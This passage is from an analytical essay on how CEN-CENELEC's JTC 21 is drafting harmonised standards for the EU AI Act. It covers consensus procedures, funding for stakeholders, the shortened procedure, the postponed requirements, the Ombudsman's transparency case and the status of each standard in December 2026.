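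They argue for such a scheme but do not test it. prEN 18281 offers some support, since it specifies how to calculate and report scores without setting a universal pass mark. The proposal is also compatible with much of what Bezombes said. He called for research to start before standardisation, but he did not say on his slide that committees should wait for the research to finish before writing anything.

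The weakness of their approach is that a provider may supply complete evidence about a poor system. A procedural standard could require the provider in the earlier example to report all 200 tests, the range from 92% to 98% and the share of night-time cases. But without a sectoral threshold, the assessor would have no agreed basis for deciding whether 92% was good enough. Where thresholds are unknown, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages, with safeguards and close monitoring. This would limit how many people an error could affect, but with recruitment software, the first applicants would still be the ones harmed by any faults the tests had missed.

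## Reaching consensus in time

Even if a committee knows how to specify and measure a property, people with different interests still have to agree on the text. European standards bodies work by consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, but not necessarily unanimity. Reaching consensus takes time, and JTC 21 has missed every deadline that the Commission and JTC 21's parent bodies gave it for the full set of standards.

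### From working draft to Official Journal

A standard starts as a draft written by experts in one of JTC 21's working groups. Work stalls if they disagree about what the standard should require, if too few of them have time to write, or if the draft does not do what the law requires. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

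When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC submit it for public enquiry. National members such as AFNOR and DIN gather comments from anyone interested and vote on the draft. The working group then has to resolve the comments, which can be slow if they reopen old disagreements. For example, a trade union might want the human oversight standard to give recruiters at least five minutes to review each application, while software companies object. The group can keep arguing, or it can write "sufficient time", which both sides can accept because it doesn't specify how long the review must take.

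The national members then hold a formal vote on the final text. If they reject it, the committee has more work to do. If they approve it, CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard, and the Commission assesses it using a checklist it agreed with them. Requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible. "Sufficient time" might well fail the first criterion, so a compromise that saves weeks in the working group could add months at this stage. The draft on risk management could face the same objection, since it lets each provider set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

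Another criterion is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than the company that makes it. A quality management standard can hardly meet this criterion, but the Act requires providers to have a quality management system, so the Commission has a good reason to make an exception.

If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal and the presumption of conformity begins. A member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference. The Commission hopes to avoid late rejections by sending officials to JTC 21's meetings. It told the Ombudsman that late rejections were common when it relied on outside consultants to assess standards.

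### Who can afford to take part

Bezombes wanted accreditation and certification bodies to contribute, as well as the consumer groups, trade unions and small firms on his October 2022 list. On another slide, he said that standards JTC 21 wrote itself must be friendly to innovation and small firms. Involving all these groups makes practical sense. A small firm can tell the committee which tests it could not afford, and a union may know how little time recruiters have for each application. If these groups first see the draft at public enquiry, the committee has to deal with such problems late.

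The demands on time and money that Bezombes described in 2019 fall unevenly on these groups. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for several years, and may get the money back if the standard suits its products. A start-up with ten employees would probably have to commit a tenth of its staff to work that might not produce a standard in time to help it.

The EU pays part of the cost for four organisations that represent groups likely to be missing. According to the European Commission, their average yearly grants are:

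- €1.65 million for Small Business Standards
- €1.37 million for ANEC, which represents consumers
- €833,000 for ECOS, an environmental coalition
- €366,000 for ETUC, the European trade union confederation

These sums have to cover standards work on every subject, including AI. The funding seems to have given the four organisations some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, which JTC 21 set up in January 2023. ECOS seems mainly to follow the work from a distance. But the Commission acknowledges that the four still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part, much as Bezombes did.

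Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. The Commission replied that industry expertise is necessary, and cited a questionnaire that the task group launched in March 2025. According to the results, more than half of JTC 21's experts were from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent.

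That figure is evidence against the claim that industry has a majority, but it does not show who has the most influence. A consultant may count as independent while working for technology companies, and someone who attends every drafting session will probably shape the text more than someone who comes twice a year. Outsiders also have little means of checking, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the Commission has no official statistics of its own.

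### Deadlines and shortcuts

Bezombes's October 2022 timeline marks 31 October 2024, apparently as the date by which the harmonised standards would be ready, and includes several question marks. The Commission's formal request of May 2023 set a deadline of 30 April 2025, the date Bezombes showed in his talk that month. The target later moved to August 2025 and then to the last quarter of 2026.

Some of this delay came from outside JTC 21. Under the 2022 timeline, the Act would already have applied by 2025, but the EU did not publish it until July 2024. The committee then had about nine months to check its drafts against the final text before the April 2025 deadline. The Commission also replaced its 2023 request with an amended one in 2025.

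In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to shorten the procedure. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before it went to public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish. The committee would address comments from the enquiry in the next version.

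Leaders of several of the standards projects objected and asked CEN and CENELEC to bring back the consensus process, according to *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* by MLex, a regulatory news service. CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that the public enquiry remained open to all national members and stakeholders and that JTC 21 had attracted wider participation than any earlier European work on AI standards.

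The defence is reasonable for the drafting group, since a few people can usually write a clearer text than a large committee, and others would still see it before publication. It is weaker on the formal vote. For example, a consumer group might comment during the enquiry that a test for pedestrian detection includes hardly any children. If enough members had voted in favour, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without correcting this. The Commission might notice the gap and refuse to cite the standard. Otherwise, manufacturers could rely on the weak test until the next version.

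There is a case for accepting some of that risk to avoid delay. Without harmonised standards, every provider has to justify its own tests, which is easier for large companies than for small ones. But it would have been better to shorten the drafting and keep a final check on important comments. CEN and CENELEC may in effect have done this for the quality management standard, since members did hold a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to the CEN-CENELEC record.

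### The EU postpones the requirements

The EU also changed the legal dates. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission presented a package to simplify EU digital rules, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. The Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk requirements to the availability of standards. Providers would not have had to comply before standards were available, but any company that disliked the requirements would have had a reason to slow the committee down.

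The final law postpones the requirements to fixed dates. Those for listed uses, such as recruitment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of requirements would have applied.

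In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which give the reasons for the law, the legislators wrote that compliance was more burdensome than expected because of "the delayed preparation of standards" and because member states were late in setting up their authorities and their arrangements for conformity assessment. Faster work by JTC 21 would therefore not have solved the whole problem. Bezombes had included conformity assessment schemes and the appointment of assessment bodies on his 2022 timeline, alongside the standards.

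The legislators also wrote that they wanted to make compliance easier without reducing protection. That aim seems only partly met, because if recruitment software wrongly rejects an applicant in early 2027, its provider will not yet have to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy or human oversight. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, will still apply.

### Agreement in the committee and public consent

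A committee can reach consensus only among the people who take part. The people a system will be used to judge, such as job applicants, mostly don't take part and may not know the committee exists. Corporate Europe Observatory took this concern to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, any consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents of the committee and its working groups. It also wanted a better balance of interests in the committee.

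The group based its legal argument on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards. The group concluded that the process of writing them should be open too.

The European Commission replied that the rulings do not extend to drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites the finished standard. It said releasing them would also harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would exclude companies that make AI systems.

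That last objection is sound, but it does not apply to the request to publish affiliations, because a company's engineer could declare an employer and still take part. The Commission's only reply on disclosure was that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. The argument about drafts is stronger in law than in practice, because the committee has made its choices by the time a standard has legal effect, and the reasons for them may appear only in minutes that the public cannot read.

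In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, the Ombudswoman noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally require of the standards bodies.

In her decision of 25 November 2026, which she announced two days later, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's part in the process. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open, and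 made several suggestions.

The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether JTC 21 is balanced or whether the public would accept its choices. CEN and CENELEC have done more than usual to inform people about AI standards, including through a website and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when they described it to the Ombudsman. But confidentiality rules cover all current projects, and ETUC has to refer readers who want details to their national standards body. Publishing affiliations and summaries of the main disagreements would be a modest improvement. It would take experts little time and let outsiders see whose objections the committee had accepted.

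### The position in December 2026

One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the whole procedure. Its public enquiry began on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission announced this on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es reported.

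CEN-CENELEC wrote in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything". This is an exaggeration, because providers still have no harmonised standard for the properties that Bezombes listed in 2021. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC took part from the beginning and argued for clear requirements, so consumer representation did not stop this standard from finishing first.

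The table gives the latest public step for the main standards.

| Subject | Standard or draft | Latest public step |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Reference in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Out for comment, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229, Part 1 | Out for comment, May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229, Part 2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229, Part 3 | In development |
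| Accuracy | prEN 18229, Part 4 | Project start, August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229, Part 5 | Project start, August 2026 |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Out for comment, March 2026; publication planned for March 2027 |
| Conformity assessment | Framework | In development, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity and datasets | Separate drafts | No reference in the Official Journal by October 2026 |

EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its public enquiry to becoming applicable as a harmonised standard. At the same pace, the standards on risk management and logging would be ready around May 2027, about seven months before the requirements for recruitment and similar uses apply. Any draft that enters enquiry after about 18 December 2026 would be ready only after those requirements apply. The standards on accuracy and robustness are the most likely to be late, since those projects formally started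 only in August. Skipping the formal vote might save time, but these subjects are technically harder than quality management and may attract more difficult comments.

If standards are missing in December 2027, providers may have to rely on guidance, which the Commission was considering in February 2026. The Commission was not planning to write common specifications, but would reconsider if finished standards proved inadequate.

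Standards for particular products will probably take even longer. The European Union now wants the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of existing product laws, such as those for medical devices. These should build on harmonised standards already cited in the Official Journal, but there are none yet for accuracy or robustness.
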